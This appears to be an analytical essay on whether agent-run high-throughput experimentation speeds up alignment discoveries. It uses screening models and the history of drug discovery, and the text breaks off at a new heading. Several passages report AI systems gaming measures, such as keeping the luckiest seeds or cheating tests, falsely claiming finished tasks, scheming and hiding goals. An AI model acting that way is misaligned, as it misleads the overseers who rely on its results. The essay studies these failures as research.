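# Whether automated high-throughput experimentation increases the rate of alignment discoveries

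## What the question asks and what each answer claims

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train a language model (a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of examples) in a particular way, test what it does, and try to explain the result. Until recently people did nearly all of this by hand, but AI agents can now do a good part of it. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code editor and a remote server, to work through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. A research agent is an agent that proposes, codes, runs and reports experiments.

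Automated high-throughput experimentation means running many alignment experiments in parallel with little human work on each. This produces more results. Researchers disagree about whether it produces more discoveries, because someone has to notice that a result is strange, confirm that it is real and work out what it means, and that work may not get easier as the number of experiments grows.

### One experiment, and then a thousand

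A team that wants to make a model less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear) might start by writing a few thousand sample conversations in which an assistant politely corrects a mistaken user. It then fine-tunes the model on them, which means briefly continuing its training on this small set so that its behaviour shifts towards the samples. Next, the team compares the model before and after on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Public benchmarks exist for many alignment problems. In an August 2026 post, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, pointed to MASK for deception and HarmBench for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). Finally, someone on the team reads a sample of what the model wrote.

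The reading is slow and easy to skip, but it may be the only part that reveals something unexpected. A reader might notice that the model now "corrects" users who were right, or that it describes its own abilities differently even though no training conversation mentioned them. A sycophancy score might not show either change. If a change looked serious, the team could investigate it with red teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour from a model) or interpretability (studying the computations inside a model that produce its outputs).

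With agents, running the experiment becomes the cheap part of the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose models small enough that each fine-tuning run took less than two hours, and ran nine agents in parallel. The agents worked a combined 800 hours over five days, at about $22 an hour for computing and model use. A team with that equipment could run the sycophancy experiment a thousand times, varying the data, training settings and model.

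It could not read the results. If each run produced 200 answers and a person needed half a minute for each, a thousand runs would take about 1,670 hours to read, or some forty working weeks. Reading takes even longer when the model under test is an agent. Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems, reports in *Analyzing long agent transcripts* that the record of a single agent's work can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), which is at least as long as a novel. So people look at the scores, and the outputs go almost entirely unread unless a program reads them.

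### Five steps to a discovery

An informative anomaly is a result that contradicts what researchers expected, is not an error, and changes what they should believe about AI models. An alignment discovery is an informative anomaly that somebody has noticed, confirmed and interpreted well enough for others to build on. The two can lie far apart in time, since an anomaly can sit in a log file for a year without anyone learning from it. A thousand experiments very probably contain more anomalies than one. How many of them become discoveries depends on the whole path, which has five steps:

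1. Choose the experiment. The team decides that sycophancy, and this way of training against it, deserve its time.
2. Run it: write the code, fine-tune the model, collect the outputs, compute the scores.
3. Notice the odd result. Somebody sees the changed self-descriptions among hundreds of ordinary answers, and stops.
4. Rule out error. The team repeats the run with new random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that start a training run off), looks for bugs, and checks whether the effect is already known.
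5. Interpret it. The team finds an explanation that predicts something new, such as which other training data would produce the same change.

Automation speeds up running experiments. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) classes this work as "specified technical execution". In March 2026, Africa expected agents to take over nearly all of it within six to twelve months, but doubted that they would soon do the rest of alignment research.

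How well models can choose what to research is in dispute. Researchers call this judgment, made before the results are in, of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing "research taste". Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built *TASTE*, a benchmark in which models judge pairs of AI safety research proposals and are scored by their agreement with experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, compared with 50% for chance and an estimated 77% for humans. This gap may close unevenly. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its makers distinguishes taste in research that is easy to verify from taste in research that is hard to verify, and expects the easy kind to improve by default because developers can score it against a metric and train towards it.

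A program can easily detect an oddity that changes a recorded score, because it can flag any score outside the usual range. It would miss the changed self-descriptions, because they don't affect any number the team thought to record.

Automation also helps with only part of the work of ruling out error. Agents can repeat a run with twenty seeds using almost no human time, which eliminates many false alarms (flagged results that turn out to be noise, bugs or already known). But repeating an experiment won't reveal that it measures something other than what its designers think it measures. Running more experiments may even add to the work of catching such errors. The agents in Wen and colleagues' study found several ways to raise their score without solving the problem, such as trying many seeds and keeping the luckiest. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and people had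 to look at the methods to know which scores to throw out.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect trouble with interpretation. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can verify success and agree on it, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. They count both deciding what a research paper implies and steering a body of research as fuzzy, and add that human judgment of such work is often systematically flawed, which leaves developers without a reliable signal for training agents.

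### What the experiments can produce

People who say that agents "do alignment research" may have any of three products in mind.

One kind of discovery is a higher score on a known problem. The sycophancy team wants to improve its benchmark result, and an agent can help by hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing the method and keeping whatever raises the score. The score measures success, and the only doubt is whether the gain carries over to a held-out benchmark, which the agent never had access to.

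Another kind of discovery is an instance of a known kind of fault. Researchers already know that models sometimes deceive, flatter or game their tests, and they want to find out whether and where a particular model does so. Most red teaming has this aim. So do the three auditing agents in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which probe another model for unwanted or hidden behaviour. In tests, they uncovered hidden goals and surfaced concerning behaviour. This kind of search has no single score to maximise, but it does have a description of the fault to check candidates against. The unforeseen tricks of the weak-to-strong agents also belong here, because their particular forms surprised the researchers but the general fault, gaming a measure of success, was already well known.

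Another kind of discovery is a phenomenon that nobody was looking for. The usual example is emergent misalignment. Researchers fine-tuned a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code. Beforehand, there was no benchmark for this behavior and no description of it that an auditor could have used.

A phenomenon of this sort is always an alignment discovery once it has been confirmed and explained. Higher scores and known faults only sometimes count as discoveries. Finding a familiar fault in a model that researchers had good reason to think free of it would change what they believe, and so might a training method that works when theory predicts it should fail. But most score gains and audit findings, even useful ones, don't change anyone's understanding of how models work. Success at producing one kind of result is therefore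 weak evidence about another, and the most impressive results so far concern scores.

### Faster per month, per experiment or per hour of attention

"Faster" is also ambiguous. One can count discoveries per month, per experiment, or per hour of human attention, and one of these rates can rise while another falls. The figures below are invented to show how.

| | By hand | With agents, same staff | With agents, more staff to check results |
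|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments a month | 20 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Human hours a month | 500 | 500 | 4,000 |
| Discoveries a month | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Experiments per discovery | 100 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Human hours per discovery | 2,500 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Both teams with agents make more discoveries per month than the team working by hand, but far fewer per experiment. The team that kept its staff constant needs fewer hours of human attention per discovery than before, while the team that hired people to sift through the many results needs more.

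*Takes on automating alignment* (2026) grants that Anthropic's agents beat human researchers but suggests that humans could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. If so, the agents did better because they ran more experiments per month, and their individual experiments were no better chosen than a person's. This is a guess, since nobody ran the comparison. Wen and colleagues are more encouraging about the demand on human attention. They report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent thinking them up. That applies to methods that can be scored, and they expect ideas that are hard to verify to appear eventually.

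Which rate matters depends on what is scarce. A low yield per experiment is tolerable when experiments cost a few dollars, but serious when each one needs a large model. The case for caring about the monthly rate is that other things are speeding up. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines vast amounts of AI labour advancing capabilities while safety work is still limited by human labour. Safety would then fall behind even if each researcher stayed as productive as before. Because it is hard to add experienced researchers, the yield per hour of their attention probably limits the monthly rate.

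Agents could also raise the rate of discovery indirectly, by taking over routine work. Wen and colleagues complain that well-specified problems take researchers' time away from the vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment. Agents could free some of that time even if they never noticed an anomaly themselves, and the rate of discovery could rise as long as supervising them did not take up all the time they freed.

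### Volume can make up for weaker judgment

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an April summary of the nine-agent experiment, states this position most plainly. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker model is available to teach it. They scored 0.97, where two human researchers had scored 0.23, on a scale where 1 is the best the strong model could do. Anthropic concluded that "the sheer volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of 'taste'". If experiments are cheap enough, agents might "brute force" their way to what a researcher with excellent taste would have found, or succeed in directions that researcher would have given up on.

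In the technical post, Wen and colleagues go a little further, calling it "debatable whether we need taste or just diversity", at least if one judges taste only by how the chosen directions turn out. They have some grounds for this, because their agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, which counts against the researchers' own taste. But the agents needed separate starting points to stay diverse. Agents without them soon crowded into the same few ideas and made less progress, so volume alone was not enough.

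Even Africa, who places the bottleneck elsewhere, relays the claim that brute force is a fairly good partial substitute for intuition in exploratory machine learning. Africa also describes a preference at Anthropic for running ten experiments on weak models over one expensive experiment on a large model.

Anthropic qualifies these claims by saying that the problem it chose was "unusually well-suited to automation", with a single objective measure of success, and it denies that the result makes current models general-purpose alignment scientists. It also says the core bottleneck could become evaluation, meaning setting experiments up well enough that people can trust the results. The technical post describes this bottleneck more narrowly, as finding metrics on which agents can improve their scores without merely fitting the quirks of one test.

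Brute force works only if something can recognise success, as the score did in the weak-to-strong experiment. Nobody can write a score in advance for a phenomenon that nobody has imagined, so "evaluation" must then include noticing and interpreting it. For such phenomena, calling evaluation the next bottleneck nearly amounts to conceding that running more experiments will not by itself produce discoveries. The case for automation is strongest for improving scores, and there is little evidence so far that it helps find unexpected phenomena.

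Two observations would count against the claim that automated high-throughput experimentation increases the rate of alignment discoveries. The first is that a laboratory runs ten times as many experiments, with varied starting points, and confirms no more informative anomalies than before. The second is that a small batch of experiments chosen by experienced researchers yields as many discoveries as a far larger batch chosen by agents, with equal effort spent on checking both.

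### Insight is the limit

The opposing view is that alignment lacks good questions and explanations far more than it lacks results. Africa locates the main bottleneck in formalization (turning a vague worry into a precise question) and in strategic judgment about which directions matter. One of Africa's examples is "deceptive alignment", roughly the worry that a model might only appear to share its developers' aims. To study it, researchers must define it precisely enough to write a test and be confident that the test measures the right thing. An AI can supply twenty candidate definitions, but Africa doubts that it can identify the one that captures the concern. Africa expects such help to make formalization roughly twice as fast, with no step change within eighteen months. In three of the five research agendas Africa considered, researchers reported that they had not yet found the right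 crisp questions.

If this is correct, cheap experiments raise the value of the people who direct them, and Africa recommends that funders stop paying for implementation and invest in researchers with good taste. But the evidence is slight. Africa calls the quantitative evidence on formalization thin and allows that taste might be a kind of search after all, in which people make short intuitive leaps that a machine could replace with a series of steps.

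Richard Ngo argues more generally, in *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights*, that important breakthroughs usually rest on a certain kind of insight. Once it is explained, a listener can immediately see that it would be important if true, as with relativity or natural selection. The essay predates today's research agents, but Ngo concedes in it that machine learning often advances without such insights, through loosely directed exploration that produces measurable gains. In alignment, he expects this approach to produce proposals that look good only because no one can spot their flaws any longer, since he thinks the pressures that make a system more capable also push it towards misalignment.

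Adam Shimi objected in the comments that insights tend to look compelling only in hindsight. Scientists on the way to a great theory relied on clumsy and partly wrong ideas, which they would have dropped early under a strict demand for compelling insight. This is close to the best argument for running many experiments, because agents can keep pursuing ideas that a discerning person would drop. Ngo still sees a role for experiments, and writes that one way to obtain new insights is to continue with empirical work "while keeping an eye out for novel phenomena". On that view, more experiments help as long as someone is watching for such phenomena.

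Another reply grants that taste is hard to automate but denies that alignment is special in this respect. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* responds to the argument that safety research depends on conceptual thinking. It points out that new work is hard to evaluate in ordinary machine learning too, so companies hoping to automate capabilities research will have to deal with the problem anyway. Bowkis and colleagues would answer that the two fields differ in their feedback, because developers can measure a capability directly but cannot safely release a powerful model to see whether it misbehaves.

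The strongest evidence against the insight view would be an automated programme finding a phenomenon that other researchers later build on, without a person choosing the question or selecting the result from the programme's output. It would also count against the view, though less strongly, if models matched experienced researchers' judgments of hard-to-verify proposals, because models can agree with experts and still be wrong.

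### Interpretation is a bottleneck that can itself be automated

Some researchers accept that people cannot read and explain everything that agents produce, and conclude that AI should do the reading. The founders of Transluce wrote in their opening letter that current methods for understanding AI require a great deal of manual work by researchers. They proposed training agents to understand the data involved, including a model's training data, internal representations and behaviour, and to explain it to people. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes Transluce's work since then on specialised oversight agents, which are trained on large amounts of safety data and learn which situations trigger failures. It also describes Docent, a tool that turns a vague description of a behaviour into a concrete checklist for searching transcripts. Anthropic gave a similar reason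 for building auditing agents, writing that human audits take time and are hard to validate.

In his talk, Carlsmith describes automating alignment research in two stages. Developers would first automate the research that experiments can check, then use its results to help automate the conceptual research that experiments cannot check.

Tools that work from a checklist need at least a vague description of what to look for, so they suit known kinds of fault. Their use for finding unexpected phenomena depends on whether an agent can report that something is odd without being told what odd would look like. A person can check an anomaly that the agent flags by examining the case, but if the agent reports that a million transcripts contain nothing of interest, the person can only trust the report or read a sample. One reader of *Oversight Assistants*, an essay on turning computing power into understanding,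 added that the plan seems to assume that its AI systems are not working against their supervisors.

This position would be hard to defend if people reading a random sample of transcripts kept finding important anomalies that the agents had passed over, or if dismissing the agents' false alarms took more expert time than reading a good sample would have. It would be equally hard to defend if the agents' explanations sounded right but failed to predict the next experiment, since that would show that the agents weren't really interpreting the results.

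All three positions place the limit somewhere along the five steps, but the position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* places it outside them, in structural barriers and in the institutional capacity that automated alignment research requires. It disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up more or less automatically as models improve. On this view, a company could have excellent research agents and still learn little from them because it had not built the organisation needed to use them well.

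## What models of search and screening predict

Much of this disagreement is about how rare real anomalies are, how often a screen raises a false alarm, and how many flagged results people can follow up. Simple models of how these quantities interact show when extra experiments would help and when they would only add to the backlog of flagged results. The models can't settle whether automation speeds up discovery, because nobody has measured most of these quantities for alignment research.

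### A ceiling set by the capacity to investigate

Suppose a laboratory runs N experiments a week, and a share p of them contain a real anomaly. A screen, which might be a program, an agent or a person skimming the outputs, flags results that look suspicious. It catches a share s of the real anomalies (its sensitivity) and flags a share f of the ordinary experiments (its false-alarm rate). The team can investigate at most C flags a week, and it correctly interprets each real anomaly it investigates with probability g.

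The number of flags a week is then

F = N[ps + (1 − p)f]

and the share of flags that are real, which is the precision of the screen, is

π = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

If the team picks flags at random when it can't get to them all, it can expect to make

D = gπ · min(F, C)

discoveries a week, where min(F, C) is whichever of the two is smaller.

The inputs in the table are illustrative, not measured. One experiment in a thousand contains a real anomaly (p = 0.001), the screen flags 80% of them (s = 0.8), the team can investigate 20 flags a week (C = 20), and it correctly interprets half of the real anomalies it investigates (g = 0.5).

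| Experiments a week | Flags, f = 0.05 | Discoveries, f = 0.05 | Flags, f = 0.005 | Discoveries, f = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 0.16 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 508 | 0.16 | 58 | 1.4 |

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, going from 100 to 1,000 experiments a week takes the team from about one discovery every six months to about one every six weeks. The team runs out of time at roughly 400 experiments a week, and D stays at gπC for any larger N, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 does not increase the discovery rate.

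The ceiling on discoveries is low because ordinary experiments outnumber anomalous ones by about a thousand to one. Even with a small false-alarm rate, only 1.6% of flags are real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% raises that share to 14%, and at 10,000 experiments a week, the same staff make nearly nine times as many discoveries.

Preclinical cancer research may show this arithmetic at work. *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?* recounts how scientists at the biotechnology firm Amgen tried to replicate 53 high-impact findings and confirmed only six, while a team at Bayer reported that only about a quarter of published preclinical studies could be replicated. With a conventional sensitivity of 80% and false-alarm rate of 5%, Amgen's result is about what one would expect if 1 in 125 tested hypotheses were true. Careless work and selective publication could also produce this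 result, so the figures don't prove that the rarity of true hypotheses was the cause. But when true hypotheses are rare enough, most of a field's positive findings can be false even if every laboratory follows the usual rules.

### What would raise the ceiling

A laboratory that runs many experiments can benefit from a stricter screen, even though such a screen usually misses more real anomalies. Suppose a strict screen catches only 40% of real anomalies but flags just one ordinary experiment in 2,000. At 100 experiments a week, it would halve the rate of discovery, to 0.02 a week. At 10,000, it would raise about nine flags a week, four of them real, and the team would make two discoveries a week with time to spare. This supports the brute-force view, provided that someone can build a screen whose score correlates with what matters.

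Ranking the flags has a similar effect. At 10,000 experiments a week, the original screen flags eight real anomalies along with 500 false ones. A perfect ranking would put all eight at the top, and the team would make four discoveries a week instead of 0.16. Ranking by importance helps further if a few anomalies matter far more than the rest. The best find in 10,000 experiments will then usually matter more than the best in 100, so running more experiments helps even when the team investigates the same number of flags.

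However, an oddity that affects no recorded score, such as the changed self-descriptions in the sycophancy experiment, can't be ranked until a person or model has read the outputs.

Agents could also investigate flags themselves, which would raise C. With ten times the capacity, the laboratory running 10,000 experiments would make 1.6 discoveries a week if the agents interpreted real anomalies as well as people do. If they succeeded a tenth as often, the gain would disappear. About 197 of the 200 flags investigated each week would be false. If the agents wrongly confirmed 5% of those, they would announce about ten false discoveries alongside the 1.6 real ones, and someone would have to screen them all.

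Choosing better experiments helps as much as improving the screen. If experienced researchers picked experiments that were ten times as likely to contain an anomaly (p = 0.01), the team would make 1.4 discoveries a week from only about 350 experiments, even with the 5% false-alarm rate. Cutting false alarms tenfold instead would give the same result but require about 3,500 experiments. In this model, choosing better experiments and running more of them are partial substitutes, but only when the screen is good.

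### New kinds of anomaly and repeat sightings

The screening model counts every real anomaly as new. In practice a laboratory that has understood a phenomenon learns little from meeting it again. A coverage model allows for this. Let q_i be the chance that a single trial turns up anomaly i. The chance that n independent trials all miss it is (1 − q_i)^n, so the expected number of distinct anomalies found after n trials is

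Σ[1 − (1 − q_i)^n]

with the sum taken over all the anomalies there are to find. The next trial adds Σ q_i(1 − q_i)^n on average, which shrinks as n grows. Returns diminish because early trials find the common anomalies and later ones mostly find them again.

How fast returns diminish depends on how many anomalies are rare. The table compares two hypothetical cases. The first has ten anomalies, each appearing in one trial in 100. The second adds 100 anomalies that each appear in one trial in 10,000, and 1,000 that each appear in one trial in a million.

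| Trials | Found, ten common anomalies only | Found, many rare anomalies as well |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 83 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 205 |

If all the anomalies are common, a laboratory should stop after about a thousand trials. If many are rare, running 100,000 trials instead of 10,000 still finds far more anomalies, though the yield per trial drops by three quarters. A team could hardly tell from its first hundred results which case it was in.

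The same pattern appears when language models attempt a problem repeatedly. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) found that the share of problems a model solves at least once grows with the number of attempts in a way that a power law often describes. This was puzzling because the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem should fall exponentially, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) showed that both can be true, using 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests that researchers had tried to get models to answer. The chance of repeated failure did fall exponentially on each one, but enough of them had such a tiny chance of success per attempt that the average failure rate fell more slowly.

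They also proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of single-attempt success rates, near zero, is proportional to the success rate raised to the power b − 1. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, ten times as many attempts would cut the unsolved share only to about a third of its previous level. One model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow this pattern because attackers succeeded on every request within their budget, leaving no long tail of hard cases to slow the average down.

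If there is a long tail of rare anomalies, brute force will keep finding things, but each discovery will take steadily more trials. Researchers in these experiments also knew how to recognize success. In alignment research, a screen would still have to pick out the rare anomalies, and its precision falls as they become rarer.

Nobody knows the q_i for AI models, but a laboratory could estimate from its own records whether more trials would be worthwhile. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies a method from ecology to the same problem in fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many generated inputs to find bugs. When ecologists sample insects in a rainforest, most species are rare and most samples contain familiar ones. They estimate the chance that the next specimen belongs to a new species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number of specimens collected. If 1,000 experiments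 had turned up 12 kinds of odd behaviour exactly once each, the chance that the next experiment would reveal a new kind would be estimated at about 12 in 1,000.

Böhme tested these estimators on six security-critical programs, over a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing, and found that their bias was reasonably low. Such estimators were needed because Google's fuzzing service, which was generating some 10 trillion inputs a day, gave each software project about the same time even though some campaigns stopped making progress within hours.

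The method estimates only the chance of finding new kinds of thing that the analysis can recognise. A fuzzer's crash detector recognises crashes, so a long run without a new crash gives no information about bugs that don't cause one. The coverage formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Research agents tend to converge on similar ideas, so a thousand of their experiments may amount to far fewer separate trials. An anomaly outside everything they think to try has q_i = 0, so no number of trials will find it.

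### Errors that reviewers miss and results that fail together

In the discussion so far, a wrong interpretation has only made the laboratory miss a discovery. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, worry that people will believe the wrong interpretation. They consider the overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next generation of AI agents is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). They imagine each generation of agents helping to assess the next, and they argue that people could end up confident in a wrong assessment even if no agent sabotages the work.

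Bowkis and colleagues argue that such an assessment depends on fuzzy tasks, such as deciding how much an honesty test on a small model reveals about a more powerful one. People do some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as judging whether an image contains a bus, but they do badly at the kind this assessment requires, so agents trained on their judgments would learn their mistakes. As a precedent, the paper cites the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely but mistakenly believed must carry light.

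But physicists did give up the aether, after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing often corrects errors of judgment. They also note that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. They argue, though, that a laboratory may not get a second try after deploying a dangerous system. This is a strong objection to letting agents decide whether a system is safe, but a much weaker one to using them to make discoveries about today's models, because another team can soon rerun a surprising experiment, with no harm done if the original claim was wrong.

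Their next premise is that errors in automated research will concentrate where reviewers miss them. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Agents also make mistakes that no human colleague would, so reviewers don't think to check for them. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. A larger volume of work makes this worse, because reviewers check it less carefully.

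The step about training has a gap, because subtle errors can become a larger share of the errors that survive review without the research becoming less reliable. Suppose agents make 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors but only 20% of the subtle ones. Then 12 or 13 errors survive review, and 64% of them are subtle. If training eliminates 80 of the obvious errors, the subtle share rises to 94%, but only eight or nine errors survive in total. The research does become less reliable if training also creates new subtle errors, for example by teaching agents to present failed work persuasively, or if reviewers relax because the work looks cleaner.

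Some evidence suggests that training leaves models with such habits. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished a task. They concede that many current errors are relatively easy to catch and that human research contains errors too. A comparison of how many errors survive review in AI and human research would settle the matter, but they don't provide one.

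Finally, they argue that the outputs of automated research are correlated because agents share weights, training data and training methods; reviewers share biases; and whole fields share assumptions. In their example, ten papers each provide evidence that a new agent is not scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave.

They make this argument without numbers, but an example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each study would certainly come out favourably if the agent were not scheming, and would have a 50% chance of doing so if it were. Starting from a 50% probability of scheming, ten favourable and independent studies would reduce that probability to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the theory shared by the studies is wrong, and that they would then come out favourably whether or not the agent was scheming. The same ten results would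 reduce the probability of scheming only to about 9%, and a thousand more favourable studies of the same kind would barely change it.

A standard formula in statistics makes a similar point about averages. If every pair of n results has correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent results. A thousand results with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten. Ten thousand are also worth about ten, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. Reducing the correlation to 0.01 would make the original thousand worth about 91. The formula may even be too kind, since it assumes one fixed correlation. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of papers can depend on each other in ways that no pairwise comparison reveals, and that the pattern can change suddenly. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had ruled this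 out would fail at once.

A laboratory can reduce correlation by using models from different developers, different methods and people who disagree. Bowkis and colleagues suggest mapping the dependencies in a formal network, or having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check properly. They warn that if an agent were simply asked to select the key papers, people would have to trust its selection instead.

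Correlated errors also undermine discoveries less than they undermine safety assessments. A team can show that a strange behaviour exists with one solid demonstration that others can repeat. Showing that a model has no dangerous behaviour requires combining many partial results, and the conclusion can be wrong if all the tests miss the same thing. Automated research could therefore make reliable discoveries of strange behaviour while still producing unreliable safety assessments.

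### Drug discovery as a test case

Drug companies have been increasing the throughput of their experiments for decades. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and three colleagues estimated that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold through the 1980s and 1990s. Testing a library of compounds against a protein had become ten times cheaper since the mid-1990s, and DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s.

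Yet Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. The 2012 paper named this trend Eroom's Law by reversing the "Moore" in Moore's Law (the steady improvement of computer chips). Approvals have roughly doubled since about 2010, but many of the newer drugs treat rare diseases, so each helps fewer patients. Scannell and Singh (2025), in *The predictive validity crisis*, still put the cost of an approved drug at 100 times its 1950 level.

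The number of approvals per year held steady at roughly 20 to 30 until about 2010, while spending grew. This history is compatible with automation producing at least as many discoveries per month as before, at a far higher cost for each.

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) presents a mathematical model to explain how so much extra testing could achieve so little. In the model, every candidate drug has a score on a laboratory test and a true usefulness in patients, which the company learns only much later, if at all. The correlation between the two across all candidates is the test's predictive validity. A company advances the candidates whose scores exceed a threshold, and the more candidates it can test, the higher it can set the threshold. The model then gives the share of advanced candidates that are really good, which is the same quantity as the precision π in the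 screening model.

They mainly found that raising predictive validity by 0.1, a gain many drug researchers would regard as too small to notice, often increases the share of advanced candidates that are good by more than testing ten times as many candidates does, and sometimes by more than testing a hundred times as many. Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate in a hundred is good and a company advances only the top-scoring one in 10,000. With a predictive validity of 0.5, about 35% of the candidates it advances will be good. Testing ten times as many and advancing the top one in 100,000 would raise this to 46%, while improving the test's validity to 0.6 would raise it to 52% with no extra testing.

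Validity also determines how much extra testing helps. If validity is only 0.1 in the same example, testing a hundred times as many candidates raises the share of good ones from 2.6% to 3.3%. Scannell and Bosley conclude that speeding up a poor test achieves little, and that companies should secure high validity first. With a valid test, more testing can help a great deal, especially when good candidates are very rare.

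Compensating for a poor test by adding more poor tests requires screening many more candidates. In one comparison, a single test with a validity of 0.9 needed 14 candidates for each good one found. Two tests at 0.7 needed 33, and three at 0.6 needed 70, with worse precision as well. A second test can even lower precision if its results agree closely with the first test's but have little to do with the truth. An AI reviewer that shares its training with the AI researcher could have this defect.

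The results depend on the model's assumptions, in particular that scores and usefulness follow a bell-shaped joint distribution. When Scannell and Bosley repeated the analysis with other distributions, the results were often similar but sometimes different. Their claim that falling validity caused the historical decline is a hypothesis, separate from the model's results. They suggest that the best tests led to good drugs and then fell out of use, because a disease with good, cheap treatments attracts little new research. In this account, companies then moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's, where the tests were worse.

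Individual cases fit this account. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* reports that researchers around 1930 got more from testing a few hundred compounds against bacterial infections in living animals than companies got around 2000 from screening some 10 million compounds against isolated bacterial targets. Research on hepatitis C drugs that act directly on the virus was impractical for lack of a workable test until scientists found a way to make the virus's genetic material replicate reliably in cell cultures. Drug Target Review attributes the more recent success of the drug companies Vertex and Regeneron to "problem choice", in which they favoured diseases with strong evidence from human genetics.

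Scannell and Bosley note that practising doctors appear to be a major source of new uses for medicines, which also bears on the value of reading outputs. Doctors can observe only about a thousand approved drugs, far fewer compounds than a screening laboratory can test. But they see the whole patient, so they can notice an effect that no one set out to measure.

Scannell and colleagues argue that companies neglect validity because it is almost impossible to measure. Candidates that fail the early tests never reach patients, so nobody learns which of them would have worked. Throughput, by contrast, is easy to count and report to management. Alignment laboratories face the same temptation to favor throughput over validity. They know how many experiments their agents ran last week, but they could find out how many anomalies the screen discarded only by having experts examine a random sample of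 results that looked ordinary.

### Rival explanations, and the limits of the analogy

Other explanations of the decline would make it less relevant to AI. The most familiar is that researchers found the easy drugs first and the remaining ones are harder to find. Scannell and Bosley object that this explanation is often circular, because its proponents judge how hard a drug is to find by how much it costs to find. Proponents may also underestimate how hard the earlier discoveries were.

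Another explanation is economic. When a patent expires, the drug becomes cheap but stays just as effective, and every later drug has to improve on it. According to Scannell, generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90% now. Competition from generics pushes research towards the diseases that have resisted treatment longest, even if ideas are as plentiful as ever. Researchers have also given up some methods for good reasons. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors tried drugs on patients with a freedom that would horrify people today, and this may have been very productive.

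These causes overlap, and their effects can't be separated because there is no comparison drug industry that kept its tests valid while everything else changed. The history does show that a large increase in throughput doesn't necessarily raise output per dollar, but it doesn't show that output would have been higher without the increase.

AI research has several advantages over drug discovery. A drug company that follows a false lead may spend years and a lot of money on clinical trials, whereas an alignment team can often expose one by repeating an experiment that takes little time or money. Existing generic drugs reduce the value of new ones, but understanding one strange behaviour in a model doesn't make understanding the next less valuable, and may suggest where to look for it. Developers also keep releasing new models with new anomalies to study, while human biology stays much the same.

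The comparison between laboratory animals and patients applies only partly to language models. A researcher who wants to understand a particular model can experiment on it directly, so validity need not be a problem. But experiments run by the thousand tend to use small models, as in Wen and colleagues' study. Drawing conclusions about larger or future models from these experiments is like drawing conclusions about patients from mice, and nobody has measured how closely the small models resemble the others.

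The analogy is most misleading about the target of the search. Drug companies know they want a safe and effective treatment, and results in patients eventually show whether they have one, so there is an outcome that even a bad test can correlate with. No such standard exists in advance for a phenomenon that nobody has imagined. A laboratory could tune its screen on surprises that researchers have already explained, but it would be assuming that the next ones will resemble them.

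## How earlier surprises about AI models were found

A laboratory would need to know how people found past surprises in order to tune a screen on them, and in a few cases the discoverers have described how they did it. Their accounts also offer a rough test of the brute-force view. If surprises come mainly from running more experiments, the discoverers should have been running a great many at the time.

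### A stray question about human values

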